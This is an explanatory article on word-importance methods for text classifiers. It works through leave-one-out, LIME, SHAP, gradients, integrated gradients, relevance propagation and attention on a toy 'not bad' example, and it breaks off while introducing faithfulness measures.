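# Word-importance explanations for text classifiers, and how their reliability depends on the model

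## What a word-importance score claims about a classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, or a department for a support ticket. Many classifiers today are neural networks with a hundred million to many billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and nobody can tell why a classifier made a decision just by reading those numbers. Word-importance methods, also called feature-attribution methods, partly address this by giving each word of a text a score for how much it changed the classifier's output on that text. The resulting list of scores is an *attribution*, which users mostly see as a coloured heat map over the text or a short list of top words.

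Researchers have proposed dozens of word-importance methods over the past decade, but they have paid less attention to whether a method that works on one classifier also works on another.

### From a review to a probability

Before a model can process a made-up review such as "Slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending is moving", a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2022), a master's thesis from Oxford, gives the example of "happy" splitting into "hap" and "py". Many methods score tokens, but users want scores for words, so someone has to combine the scores of each word's pieces, as Lai, Cai and Tan (2019) did for the language model BERT in *Many Faces of Feature Importance*.

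The classifier's output is a probability for each label. There are two common ways of getting one.

An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, processes the whole text at once, so its internal representation of each token can depend on the words on either side. To turn it into a classifier, a developer adds a classification layer on top and trains the combined model on labelled reviews, a step called fine-tuning. The layer produces one raw number per label. The softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to each number and dividing each result by their sum. If the layer produces 2.0 for positive and −0.8 for negative, the probability of positive is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^−0.8), or about 0.94.

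A decoder, such as GPT, Llama or Qwen, predicts the next token from the tokens before it, and it can classify without an extra layer. The developer puts the review into a prompt with an instruction to answer "positive" or "negative", then reads the probability the model gives each of those words as the next token. The rest of the vocabulary is irrelevant, so Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rescale the probabilities over the label words alone in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*. If "positive" gets 0.60, "negative" gets 0.04, and other tokens get the remaining 0.36, the rescaled probability of positive is 0.60 / 0.64, again 0.94.

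The decoder's figure of 0.94, unlike the other 0.94, depends on the wording of the prompt and the choice of label words, so an attribution for it describes the model and the prompt together. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues keep the prompt fixed and edit only the review.

Encoders are usually fine-tuned and decoders are usually prompted, but this is more a convention than a necessity. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, associate fine-tuning with models of up to about a billion parameters and prompting with larger ones. Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, nevertheless fine-tuned decoders as classifiers. They used the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, which Meta trained separately on the same two trillion tokens. Llama-2 is a clear example of a model family, which is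 a set of models that share an architecture and a training recipe and differ mainly in size.

### What the number means

The simplest score is the one that Zhang and colleagues use. Delete a word, run the classifier again, and take the difference:

score(word) = P(predicted label | full text) − P(predicted label | text without the word)

If deleting "superb" lowers the probability of the positive label from 0.94 to 0.71, "superb" scores 0.23. If deleting "slow" raises it from 0.94 to 0.97, "slow" scores −0.03, because it counted against the label. Other methods use gradients, simplified local models or averages over many combinations of words, but they all produce scores for how much a particular word moved a particular prediction.

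A word's importance score needs a point of comparison. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as dividing up the difference between the model's output on the actual input and its output on some reference. For a review, the reference could be the same text with every word blanked out. A different reference can give different scores for the same model and review, and Sarpong and Commey conclude that no method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It is hard to say how bad that is, because methods with different references measure different quantities and can disagree without either being wrong. But a score is nearly uninterpretable unless it is reported with its method and reference.

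People also tend to read more into a score than it measures. Suppose a second invented review calls a film "brilliant" and "gripping", and the classifier rates it positive with probability 0.96. Deleting "brilliant" lowers the probability to 0.94, and deleting "gripping" lowers it to 0.93, so the words score 0.02 and 0.03. Deleting both lowers it by 0.46, to 0.50. Either word is enough to keep the probability high, and a list with one number per word cannot record this. Heat maps depend on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the linearity assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. They describe it as a working assumption of the field and decline to endorse it.

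A score concerns the label the model predicted, whether or not that label is correct. If the model labels a sarcastic review positive, a good attribution gives high scores to the mock praise, which helps a developer find the cause of the error. Sarpong and Commey add that most methods compute associations relative to a reference, and that reading the scores as causal effects requires further assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state.

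Finally, the scores are local, meaning they describe one prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves overall. The two can differ even in very simple models. A linear classifier has one fixed weight per word for the whole dataset, but as Lai and colleagues point out, its top words for a given review are still local, since only words in that review can make the list. Averaging local scores over thousands of reviews gives a global ranking of words but loses information. "Slow" might count against a film in one review and in its favour in another ("a slow-burning triumph"), so its average score could be near zero even though it mattered in both.

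### Faithfulness, plausibility and stability

Lai and colleagues show the top ten words for one restaurant review, using four models and two scoring methods for each. "Fresh" and "favorite" appear in seven of the eight lists. The eighth, which comes from BERT's attention weights (the model's internal weighting of tokens against one another), has neither word and includes a full stop. That looks wrong, but we can't tell from the list alone whether attention weights are a poor scoring method or BERT really relied on the full stop.

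*Faithfulness* is how well an attribution matches what the model's prediction depends on, and *plausibility* is how well it matches what people find convincing. Researchers often measure plausibility as overlap with words that human readers have marked as evidence. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets with such markings, including film reviews. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) emphasises that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct and whether or not the explanation is faithful.

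*Stability* is how little an attribution changes in response to a change that should not matter. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) define it for infinitesimal changes to the input and find several popular methods unstable. Words cannot change by infinitesimal amounts, so studies of text use typos, synonyms or paraphrases instead. Zhang and colleagues measure the flip rate, which is the share of texts whose highest-scoring word changes after such an edit. They also compute it for only the texts whose predicted label stayed the same. Other studies keep the text fixed and change the random seed used in training.

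An attribution can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose a classifier has learned that reviews naming a certain director tend to be positive. A faithful method will rank the director's name first, which will look absurd to anyone who expects words of praise. A plausible but unfaithful attribution is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, because the sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending, used in a courtroom, may be the worst case.

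There is experimental evidence that word-importance scores can be faithful without being stable. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) trained the same classifiers twice, changing only the random starting values of the layers above the pretrained encoder. The two versions agreed on the vast majority of labels. But for BERT on SST2, a dataset of single sentences from film reviews, the top-scoring quarter of tokens in each version overlapped by only 63% with the scoring method KernelSHAP and 53% with Integrated Gradients. The KernelSHAP scores still tracked the model. When the researchers blanked out tokens in order of score, they had to remove an average of 22% of the text before the label changed, compared with 61% in random order. Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause of the instability, because several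 words may praise the film and each is evidence for the same label.

Researchers disagree about whether such instability counts against a scoring method. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a common assumption under which it does. If a model gives similar outputs on similar inputs, its reasoning must have been similar, so a faithful explanation should be similar too. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) rejects this assumption on the grounds that a long computation ends in one of only a few labels, so the model can compute the same label differently after the text is edited. A faithful method should then give different scores. This objection seems right, especially when there are only two labels, and it applies equally to a retrained model. Agarwal and colleagues partly address it with measures that compare the change in the explanation to the change in the model's internal representation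 or output.

An explanation method can easily be stable without being faithful. If a method always gave the top score to the first word, its top-scored word would stay the same after almost any edit, but the score would reveal nothing about the classifier. Zhang and colleagues, who mainly measure the flip rate, acknowledge that a model can be "stable yet stably misleading".

An attribution can also be plausible or stable without being both. If "superb" is the top word in the film review, and "moving" replaces it after a typo elsewhere is corrected, both lists look sensible but the attribution is unstable. An attribution that ranks the full stop highest after every edit is stable, but few readers would find it convincing.

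Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to establish, because nobody has the model's true reasoning to compare against. Researchers rely on indirect tests, such as removing the highest-scoring words and checking how the predicted probability changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls validating faithfulness an open problem, because these tests make different assumptions and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

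### Does a method carry over to another model?

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, judged for a particular model and task. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering. On this view, it makes little sense to call a method faithful without naming the model. For a long time, that model was nearly always a small encoder. The Oxford thesis notes that the papers that introduced the evaluation methods generally applied them to the base version of BERT or one of its variants.

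Zhang and colleagues report that many organisations are moving their classifiers from encoders to decoders, so it has become pressing to know whether an explanation method that passed its tests on BERT still works on a much larger decoder. This is hard to study because the move usually changes architecture and size at once. BERT-base is an encoder with 110 million parameters, while the largest model Zhang and colleagues examine, a version of Llama, is a decoder with 70 billion, more than 600 times as many.

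Earlier work on the effect of model size alone has had mixed results. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) summarises two comparisons. One found no clear effect of size on the faithfulness or plausibility of explanations. The other compared four sizes of the encoder DeBERTaV3 and found that the larger models' explanations were more faithful but no more plausible.

Rai and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can differ in which words are scored as most important. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, their 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 was 89.0% accurate and the 70-billion version 92.3%. They compared the top three words for each model under the scoring method LIME and found an average overlap of 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, two lists of three words that share one word have an overlap of 0.2. The models may depend on different words, or LIME may be unreliable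 for one or both of them, and we can't tell which from the overlap alone.

Auditors need to know whether the method works on the model they are auditing, because they must accept or reject the highlighted reason for a decision. Developers who use the highlights to find out why a classifier fails need to know this too, as does anyone who replaces a validated model with a smaller or newer one and expects the old explanations to hold.

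## How the scores are computed

Some word-importance methods rerun the classifier on altered copies of a text and use only its outputs. Others use the classifier's internals (its gradients, attention weights or layer activations). Nearly all of these methods can be worked through by hand on a two-word review.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives an empty text a 0.5 probability of being positive, "not" 0.4, "bad" 0.1 and "not bad" 0.8. Let *n* be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let *b* do the same for "bad". One formula then reproduces all four values:

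f(n, b) = 0.5 − 0.1n − 0.4b + 0.8nb

Each word on its own makes the text less positive. The last term, the interaction, adds 0.8 only when both words are present, so "not bad" scores 0.3 higher than the empty text. The methods differ mainly in how much of that 0.8 they assign to each word.

### Leave-one-out

The deletion score from the previous section is called leave-one-out, or occlusion. Deleting "not" lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, so "not" scores 0.7. Deleting only "bad" lowers it from 0.8 to 0.4, so "bad" scores 0.4. Scoring a text of M words takes M + 1 runs of the classifier and requires only its output probabilities.

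The two scores add up to 1.1, although the text is only 0.3 more positive than an empty one. Deleting either word removes the interaction, so each word's score includes all of it. Zhao and colleagues attribute this kind of problem to the method's assumption that words act independently. Redundant words, such as "brilliant" and "gripping" in the earlier example, cause the opposite error. Each scores close to zero because the other is still in the text.

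The main choice is the removal operator, which determines how a word is removed. The user can delete the word, replace it with a mask token, or substitute another word. This choice affects the score. If the classifier gives "very bad" 0.05, then replacing "not" with "very" yields a score of 0.75 instead of 0.7. Deletion also tends to produce text unlike anything in the training data, and Zhao and colleagues note that models can stay confident on shortened inputs that make no sense. ReAGent uses the encoder RoBERTa to propose more natural replacements, but it is slow. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed it at 17.5 seconds per film review on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 0.63 seconds for a plain gradient.

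### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the classifier near one text with a linear model, whose coefficients become the word scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make N copies of the text, each with a random selection of words deleted.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight for its closeness to the original x, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how fast the weight falls.
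4. Fit g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + w_M z_M, where zᵢ is 1 if word i is present, by minimising the sum of π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² over the copies.

Ribeiro and colleagues use 5,000 copies in their timing example. They also cap the number of words in the explanation and choose them with Lasso, a regression that sets small coefficients to zero. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), the standard software fits a ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients a little. When LIME for text deletes a word, it deletes every occurrence at once, so a word that appears twice gets a single score.

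"Not bad" has only four possible copies. If all four have equal weight, a word's score is the average probability for copies with the word minus the average for copies without it. The averages are 0.6 with "not" and 0.3 without it, so "not" scores 0.3. The average is 0.45 both with and without "bad", so "bad" scores 0.0. The intercept is 0.3, so the linear model gives the full text 0.6. This is 0.2 below the classifier's 0.8 because the linear model has no term for the interaction between the two words.

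The weight on the empty text is a setting of the explanation method, and lowering it changes the scores even though the classifier stays the same. At a weight of 0.1, with the other weights still at 1, the scores become 0.58 and 0.28. As the weight approaches zero, they approach the leave-one-out scores of 0.7 and 0.4, because three coefficients can fit the three remaining texts exactly.

In practice the user sets this weight indirectly, through σ. For text, D is the cosine distance, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that the weight then depends only on how many words are missing. A copy without "superb" gets the same weight as a copy without "the". Deleting s of d words gives a distance of 1 − √(1 − s/d), so the empty text is at distance 1. At the software's default width, 0.25 on this scale, its weight is less than a thousandth of the original's. But a copy that the sampler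 draws a hundred times also counts a hundred times in the fit, so giving little weight to copies with many deletions doesn't necessarily put LIME close to leave-one-out. A user therefore can't tell from the kernel alone which of the two pairs of scores to expect.

Random sampling also adds noise. A text with ten distinct words has 1,024 possible copies, and 5,000 draws will cover most of them. A text with a hundred distinct words has about 10³⁰, so two runs use almost entirely different copies and can rank the words differently. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weights, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The easiest precaution is to repeat the explanation with several random seeds and see whether the top words change.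 Ribeiro and colleagues also suggest showing users the error of the linear fit, which is useful because more samples will not remove the 0.2 miss on "not bad".

LIME can still be useful for finding problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't reveal. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The top words for one post included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

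### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP framework (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on them. The score of word i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other words. The factorials have a simple interpretation. Start from the empty text, add the words in some order, and record how much the probability changes when word i arrives. The Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders.

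The words in "not bad" can be added in two orders. If "not" is added first, it lowers the probability by 0.1, and "bad" then raises it by 0.4. If "bad" is added first, it lowers the probability by 0.4, and "not" then raises it by 0.7. The average change is 0.3 for "not" and 0.0 for "bad". These sum to 0.3, the difference between the probability with both words (0.8) and with neither (0.5).

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among additive explanations, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), an absent word must score zero (missingness), and a word's score must not fall if the model changes so that the word contributes at least as much in every context (consistency). The proof is sound, but it assumes a definition of f(S) when words are missing. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output given the remaining words, then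 approximate it by assuming that the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. A user who deletes or masks words is computing a different quantity, and Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear how to pick the right replacement.

Exact computation takes 2^M runs, or 4,096 for a twelve-word review and more than a billion for a thirty-word one. KernelSHAP avoids this by sampling copies and fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that lead to Shapley values:

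π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, s) · s · (M − s) ]

Here s is the number of words present, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s of the M words. The weight is infinite for the empty text and the full text, so the linear model must match the classifier on both. For "not bad", this fixes the intercept at 0.5 and makes the scores sum to 0.3. The best fit to the other two texts again gives scores of 0.3 and 0.0.

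LIME with equal weights gave the same answer only because the text has two words. With three words, each word has four possible contexts: neither of the other words, only the first, only the second, or both. Equal weighting gives each context a weight of 1/4, while the Shapley formula gives them weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's usual weights do not in general recover Shapley values, and so violate local accuracy, consistency or both.

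Sampled Shapley values are noisy too. In the toy example, "not" contributes either −0.1 or 0.7 in a random order, so its estimated score has a standard error of 0.4 divided by the square root of the number of orders drawn, or 0.04 after 100 orders. With only four orders, there is a one-in-eight chance that all four are the same, which gives "not" a score of −0.1 or 0.7 instead of its exact value of 0.3. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, found noticeable variation between KernelSHAP runs on DistilBERT, a small encoder, and steadier results from integrated gradients. The study is weak evidence about sampling noise because it is small, reports no measure of the variation, and attributes some of it to changes in the input format and background data.

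### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as an input changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds the gradients for all the words with one forward and one backward pass. This takes much less computation than rerunning the model thousands of times, but it requires access to the model's weights.

In the toy classifier, *n* and *b* can vary continuously from 0 to 1. At the full text, the gradient for "not" is −0.1 + 0.8b = 0.7, and the gradient for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.8n = 0.4. These equal the leave-one-out scores because f is linear in each variable when the other is fixed. Real classifiers are rarely linear in this way. Replacing n with n² in the formula doesn't change the four probabilities, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but it doubles the gradient for "not" to 1.4.

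Nor do real classifiers have one dial per word. A model represents each token as a vector called an embedding, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base, so each token gets 768 gradients. One way to combine them is to take the length of the gradient vector, which is never negative and so cannot mark a word as evidence against the label. The other common way, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

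score(token) = Σₖ xₖ · ∂f/∂xₖ

This score can be positive or negative. In the toy example, the scores are again 0.7 and 0.4 because both inputs are 1. Zhao and colleagues list several weaknesses of raw gradients and their variants. Shifting all the inputs by a constant can change the scores even when the predictions stay the same, and the methods handle inputs of zero badly.

Another problem is that a confident prediction has small gradients for every word, however much the words matter together. This is because the slope of a probability p with respect to its log-odds is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.06 at p = 0.94. Using the logit, the model's raw score for the label, instead of the probability removes this effect. The choice of output also affects other methods, and not only by rescaling their scores. Converting the toy classifier's four probabilities to log-odds gives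 "not" a Shapley value of 1.59 and "bad" a value of −0.20, so "bad" goes from neutral to counting against the label even though the classifier has not changed.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients, introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), uses gradients from many points on the way from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual text. The score for input i is

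IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

where x is the text, x′ is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1. Software replaces the integral with an average over a fixed number of steps, each needing a forward and a backward pass. Huang and Chan used 16 steps, which took 6.45 seconds per film review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

For "not bad" with the empty text as the baseline, both inputs equal α along the path. The gradient for "not" is −0.1 + 0.8α, which averages 0.3, and the gradient for "bad" is −0.4 + 0.8α, which averages 0.0. The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a score.

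Completeness also lets the user check, with almost no extra computation, whether there are enough steps. Averaging the toy model's gradients at α = 1/16, 2/16 and so on up to 1 gives scores of 0.325 and 0.025, which add up to 0.35 instead of 0.30. The user can reduce a gap like this by taking more steps or sampling the midpoints of the intervals. The check doesn't show whether the baseline was sensible.

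The baseline can change the result completely. With "bad" as the baseline, "not" scores 0.7 and "bad" scores 0, because only "not" differs between the two texts. These scores explain well why "not bad" is more positive than "bad", but they explain poorly why it is more positive than an empty text. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* suggests a vector of zeros as the baseline for text, and says that most networks have a baseline for which the prediction is near zero. Such a baseline may be hard to find in a two-label task. If the empty text scores 0.5, as it does here, the attribution accounts for only 0.3 of the 0.8, and the user should report both numbers. Zhao and colleagues consider the criteria for choosing a baseline unsettled.

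The scores also depend on the path, because they are affected by the model's behaviour at points such as a half-strength "not", which corresponds to no word. If n is replaced with n², the scores computed from the empty text become 0.43 and −0.13, although the classifier's output on every real text is unchanged. Several sets of axioms single out integrated gradients along the straight path, but Sarpong and Commey observe that each of those results fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

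### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, so that the parts add up to the whole: Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ←ⱼ. The method takes about as long as computing a gradient, but it requires access to every layer's activations and a rule for dividing the relevance at each kind of layer.

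The scores can depend on the rule for dividing a neuron's contribution among its inputs. Suppose the toy classifier computes the interaction between "not" and "bad" with a hidden neuron h = max(0, n + b − 1), which is 1 only if both words are present, and adds 0.8h to the output. The neuron's inputs are "not", "bad" and the constant −1. If the rule divides the 0.8 in proportion to all three, each word receives 0.8 and the constant receives −0.8, so the words' final scores are 0.7 and 0.4. If the rule divides it between the words alone, each receives 0.4, and the final scores are 0.3 and 0.0.

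Lundberg and Lee treat this method as a special case of DeepLIFT with the reference input fixed at zero. DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on the reference input. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, neither method is implementation-invariant, meaning that two networks that compute the same function can get different scores. SHAP and integrated gradients do not have this problem.

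### Attention weights

In a transformer, the architecture behind both BERT and Llama, each layer updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens. The attention weights set the proportions. In the notation of *Assessing the Interpretability of Large Language Models*, with the usual scaling included, the weight that token i gives to token j is

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

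where q (query) and k (key) are vectors that the layer computes from each token and d is their length. The layer then outputs Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, a weighted sum of a third set of vectors called values. To turn the weights into word scores, a user reads off the row for the token from which the model predicts the label. The weights come free with an ordinary forward pass. The user still has to choose a layer and decide how to combine its attention heads, which each compute their own weights. A variant called attention rollout combines the weights across layers.

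The four probabilities in the toy example don't determine the attention weights. One model could produce the same probabilities with 90% of its attention weight on "not", and another with 90% on "bad". Because attention weights are all positive and sum to one, they also cannot show that a word counted against the label.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a debate over whether attention weights explain anything. In 2019 Jain and Wallace found that attention weights often correlated weakly with other measures of importance, and that a model could make much the same predictions with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter responded that the answer depends on how one defines and tests an explanation.

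Attention weights correlate weakly with other importance measures, but this is not decisive because those measures also disagree with one another. The way attention is computed gives a better reason to doubt the weights. Each token contributes its weight times its value vector, so a heavily weighted token with a small value vector adds little. By the later layers, each vector also contains information from the surrounding tokens, so a large weight on "bad" may reflect information that came from "not".

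More recent evidence is mixed. Kancharla found that attention rollout on DistilBERT often emphasised punctuation and the special token that opens every input. Several methods beat raw attention when Huang and Chan held the attention pattern fixed in their faithfulness tests. But in their main tests on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, last-layer attention had the best average of eight methods on one measure and the second best on the other. So attention is not always useless as an explanation, but it should be tested on a particular classifier before anyone relies on it.

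### Why correct methods disagree

The table collects the toy scores together with what each method costs and requires.

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Cost for M words | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.7 | 0.4 | M + 1 runs | Probabilities |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.0 | One run per copy, e.g. 5,000 | Probabilities |
| LIME, no weight on empty text | 0.7 | 0.4 | As above | Probabilities |
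| Shapley values, exact | 0.3 | 0.0 | 2^M runs | Probabilities |
| Gradient times input | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Weights |
| Integrated gradients, empty baseline | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per step | Weights |
| Relevance propagation | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.4 or 0.0 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass | Weights and activations |
| Attention | Not determined | Not determined | 1 forward pass | Attention weights |

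All of these scores are arithmetically correct. The scores 0.7 and 0.4 add the whole interaction to each word's own effect (−0.1 + 0.8 and −0.4 + 0.8), while 0.3 and 0.0 add half of it (−0.1 + 0.4 and −0.4 + 0.4). The first pair measures how much the model's output would change if someone removed that word from this text, and the second gives each word's share of the difference in output between this text and an empty one.

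The classifier uses the word "bad" even though its Shapley value is 0.0, since deleting it lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.4 and changes the label to negative. A reader who confuses the questions that the two methods answer could miss this. Leave-one-out is more useful here for finding which edits would change a decision.

Shapley values work better than leave-one-out for the redundant review. If "brilliant" and "gripping" are the only two players and the rest of the review stays fixed, their Shapley values are 0.225 and 0.235, which add up to the 0.46 that the pair contributes. Leave-one-out gave them 0.02 and 0.03, so a reader could easily conclude that neither word mattered.

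Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. If they share a removal operator that produces the same unnatural texts, their agreement is not strong evidence that both are right. Determining whether a score is faithful requires testing it against the model.

### What changes for a prompted decoder

A decoder's input includes an instruction as well as the review, and most methods score every token of both. Huang and Chan's prompt for film reviews, for instance, tells the model to answer only with "Positive" or "Negative", and those two words receive scores too. Shilpika and colleagues found that words marking the structure of a prompt, such as "Question", often score high. How the tokeniser splits a word also affects its score. In their examples, "Passage", which the models split in two, scored lower than "Question", which stayed whole.

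Editing only the review, as Zhang and colleagues do, keeps the instruction out of the scores. The baseline is then the full prompt with an empty review, and the model may give it a probability of "positive" far from 0.5. Computing Shapley values or integrated gradients for the whole prompt and then hiding the instruction's scores is not equivalent, because the remaining scores no longer add up to a meaningful total.

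Label words may also span several tokens. If a tokeniser splits "unfavourable" into "un" and "favourable", the probability of the label is the probability of "un" times the probability of "favourable" after "un", for example 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Using only the first token would give 0.5, which includes the probability of other answers that start with "un", such as "unclear".

Shilpika and colleagues handle longer answers by scoring a prompt token on the whole response:

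score = log [ P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token unknown) ]

The denominator is the average probability of the label across every token that could fill the position, weighted by how likely the model finds each token there. Suppose only "not" and "very" could come before "bad", both are equally likely, and the probability of "positive" is 0.8 with "not" and 0.05 with "very". The average is 0.425, so "not" scores log(0.8 / 0.425), or 0.63. This method compares the word with plausible alternatives instead of leaving a gap, but the full calculation has to consider the entire vocabulary at each position. Shilpika and colleagues tried it on seven prompts and eight models, none larger than about 1.7 billion parameters.

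Access to the model is often the tightest constraint. Anyone who runs a decoder locally can get its probabilities and gradients. A company that hosts a model may return only text, which rules out gradients and attention and means leave-one-out can compare only the returned labels. In the toy example, deleting either word changes the label from positive to negative, so both words would score 1 and the difference between 0.7 and 0.4 would disappear. If the service samples its answers at random, a user can estimate the probability by asking repeatedly. With a true probability of 0.8 and 100 answers per input, the standard error is 0.04, but leave-one-out alone then takes 1,300 calls for a twelve-word review. Asking the model which words mattered takes far fewer calls, but its answer is generated text, not a measurement of the kind described here.

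### PLEX and Grad-ELLM

Two recent methods try to lower the cost for language-model classifiers. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025), in *PLEX*, train a small network to predict the scores that LIME or SHAP would give. A BERT-style classifier produces one vector for each token and another for the whole text, from which it computes the label. PLEX passes the text vector and a word's vector through two identical copies of the small network, an arrangement known as a Siamese network, and takes the cosine similarity of the two results as the word's score. If s is the score from LIME or SHAP, training minimises

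loss = α · |s| · |similarity − s|

where α is a scaling constant. The factor |s| makes the network concentrate on words with large scores. For "not bad", PLEX would aim for whichever pair of scores its teacher supplied, so it inherits the teacher's choice of question along with the teacher's errors.

PLEX has to be trained before it can explain a text. Rahulamathavan and colleagues used 400 sentences per class and needed about one hour to collect LIME scores, or three for SHAP, plus about six hours of training for each task. After that, explaining a short text took about half a second, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with 256 altered copies. They report more than 92% agreement with LIME and SHAP, but agreement on the most important words is lower. On emotion classification, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, and their top two words overlapped by 55%.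 That may be enough for scanning thousands of texts, but hardly for justifying a single decision. The classifiers were all versions of BERT and RoBERTa with 110 to 355 million parameters, despite the "LLM" in the paper's title, so PLEX remains untested on large decoders.

Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan built for decoders, combines attention with gradients. At the position where the model is about to produce its answer, a layer's attention output is a weighted sum of the value vectors of the input tokens. Grad-ELLM computes how sensitive the answer's logit is to each component c of that output, and scores token i as

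Hᵢ = max(0, Σ_c w_c · λᵢ · vᵢ_c)

where w_c is the gradient for component c, λᵢ is the token's attention-based weight and vᵢ_c is component c of its value vector. This deals with one of the objections to raw attention, since a heavily attended token scores low if its value vector hardly affects the answer. The method then adds up the scores from several layers. It took 0.32 seconds per film review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about as long as reading off the attention weights.

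Some of the method's design choices limit what the scores can show. Taking the maximum with zero discards all evidence against the label, so "slow" could never score below zero in a positive review. λ is the similarity between query and key, used instead of the usual attention weights and rescaled so that the lowest token in the input gets 0 and the highest gets 1. The lowest token therefore scores zero however much it matters. Because the method explains only the answer's logit, a word that raises the logits of "positive" and "negative" equally can score high without affecting the choice between them.

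In Huang and Chan's tests, Grad-ELLM had the best average on a measure based on removing important words, but no method dominated when they kept those words instead. They chose Grad-ELLM's number of layers separately for each dataset and model, using the same measures they then used to compare the methods, but ran nearly all the competing methods on default settings. Tuning may therefore explain part of Grad-ELLM's lead on the removal measure.

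## How to test whether the scores are faithful

Most tests of faithfulness remove words from the text and rerun the classifier. If the prediction depends on the top-scored words, removing them should sharply lower the probability of the predicted label, and keeping only those words should leave it nearly unchanged.

### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

DeYoung and colleagues made each of these expectations into a measure:

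comprehensiveness = P(predicted label | full text) − P(predicted label | text without the top words)

sufficiency = P(predicted label | full text) − P(predicted label | top words only)

A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. For example, a classifier might rate the review "Slow start, but the acting is superb and the ending is moving" positive with probability 0.94, and an attribution might rank "superb" first and "moving" second. If removing these two words lowers the probability to 0.45, comprehensiveness is 0.94 − 0.45 = 0.49. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.92 to the two words alone, sufficiency is 0.94 − 0.92 = 0.02.

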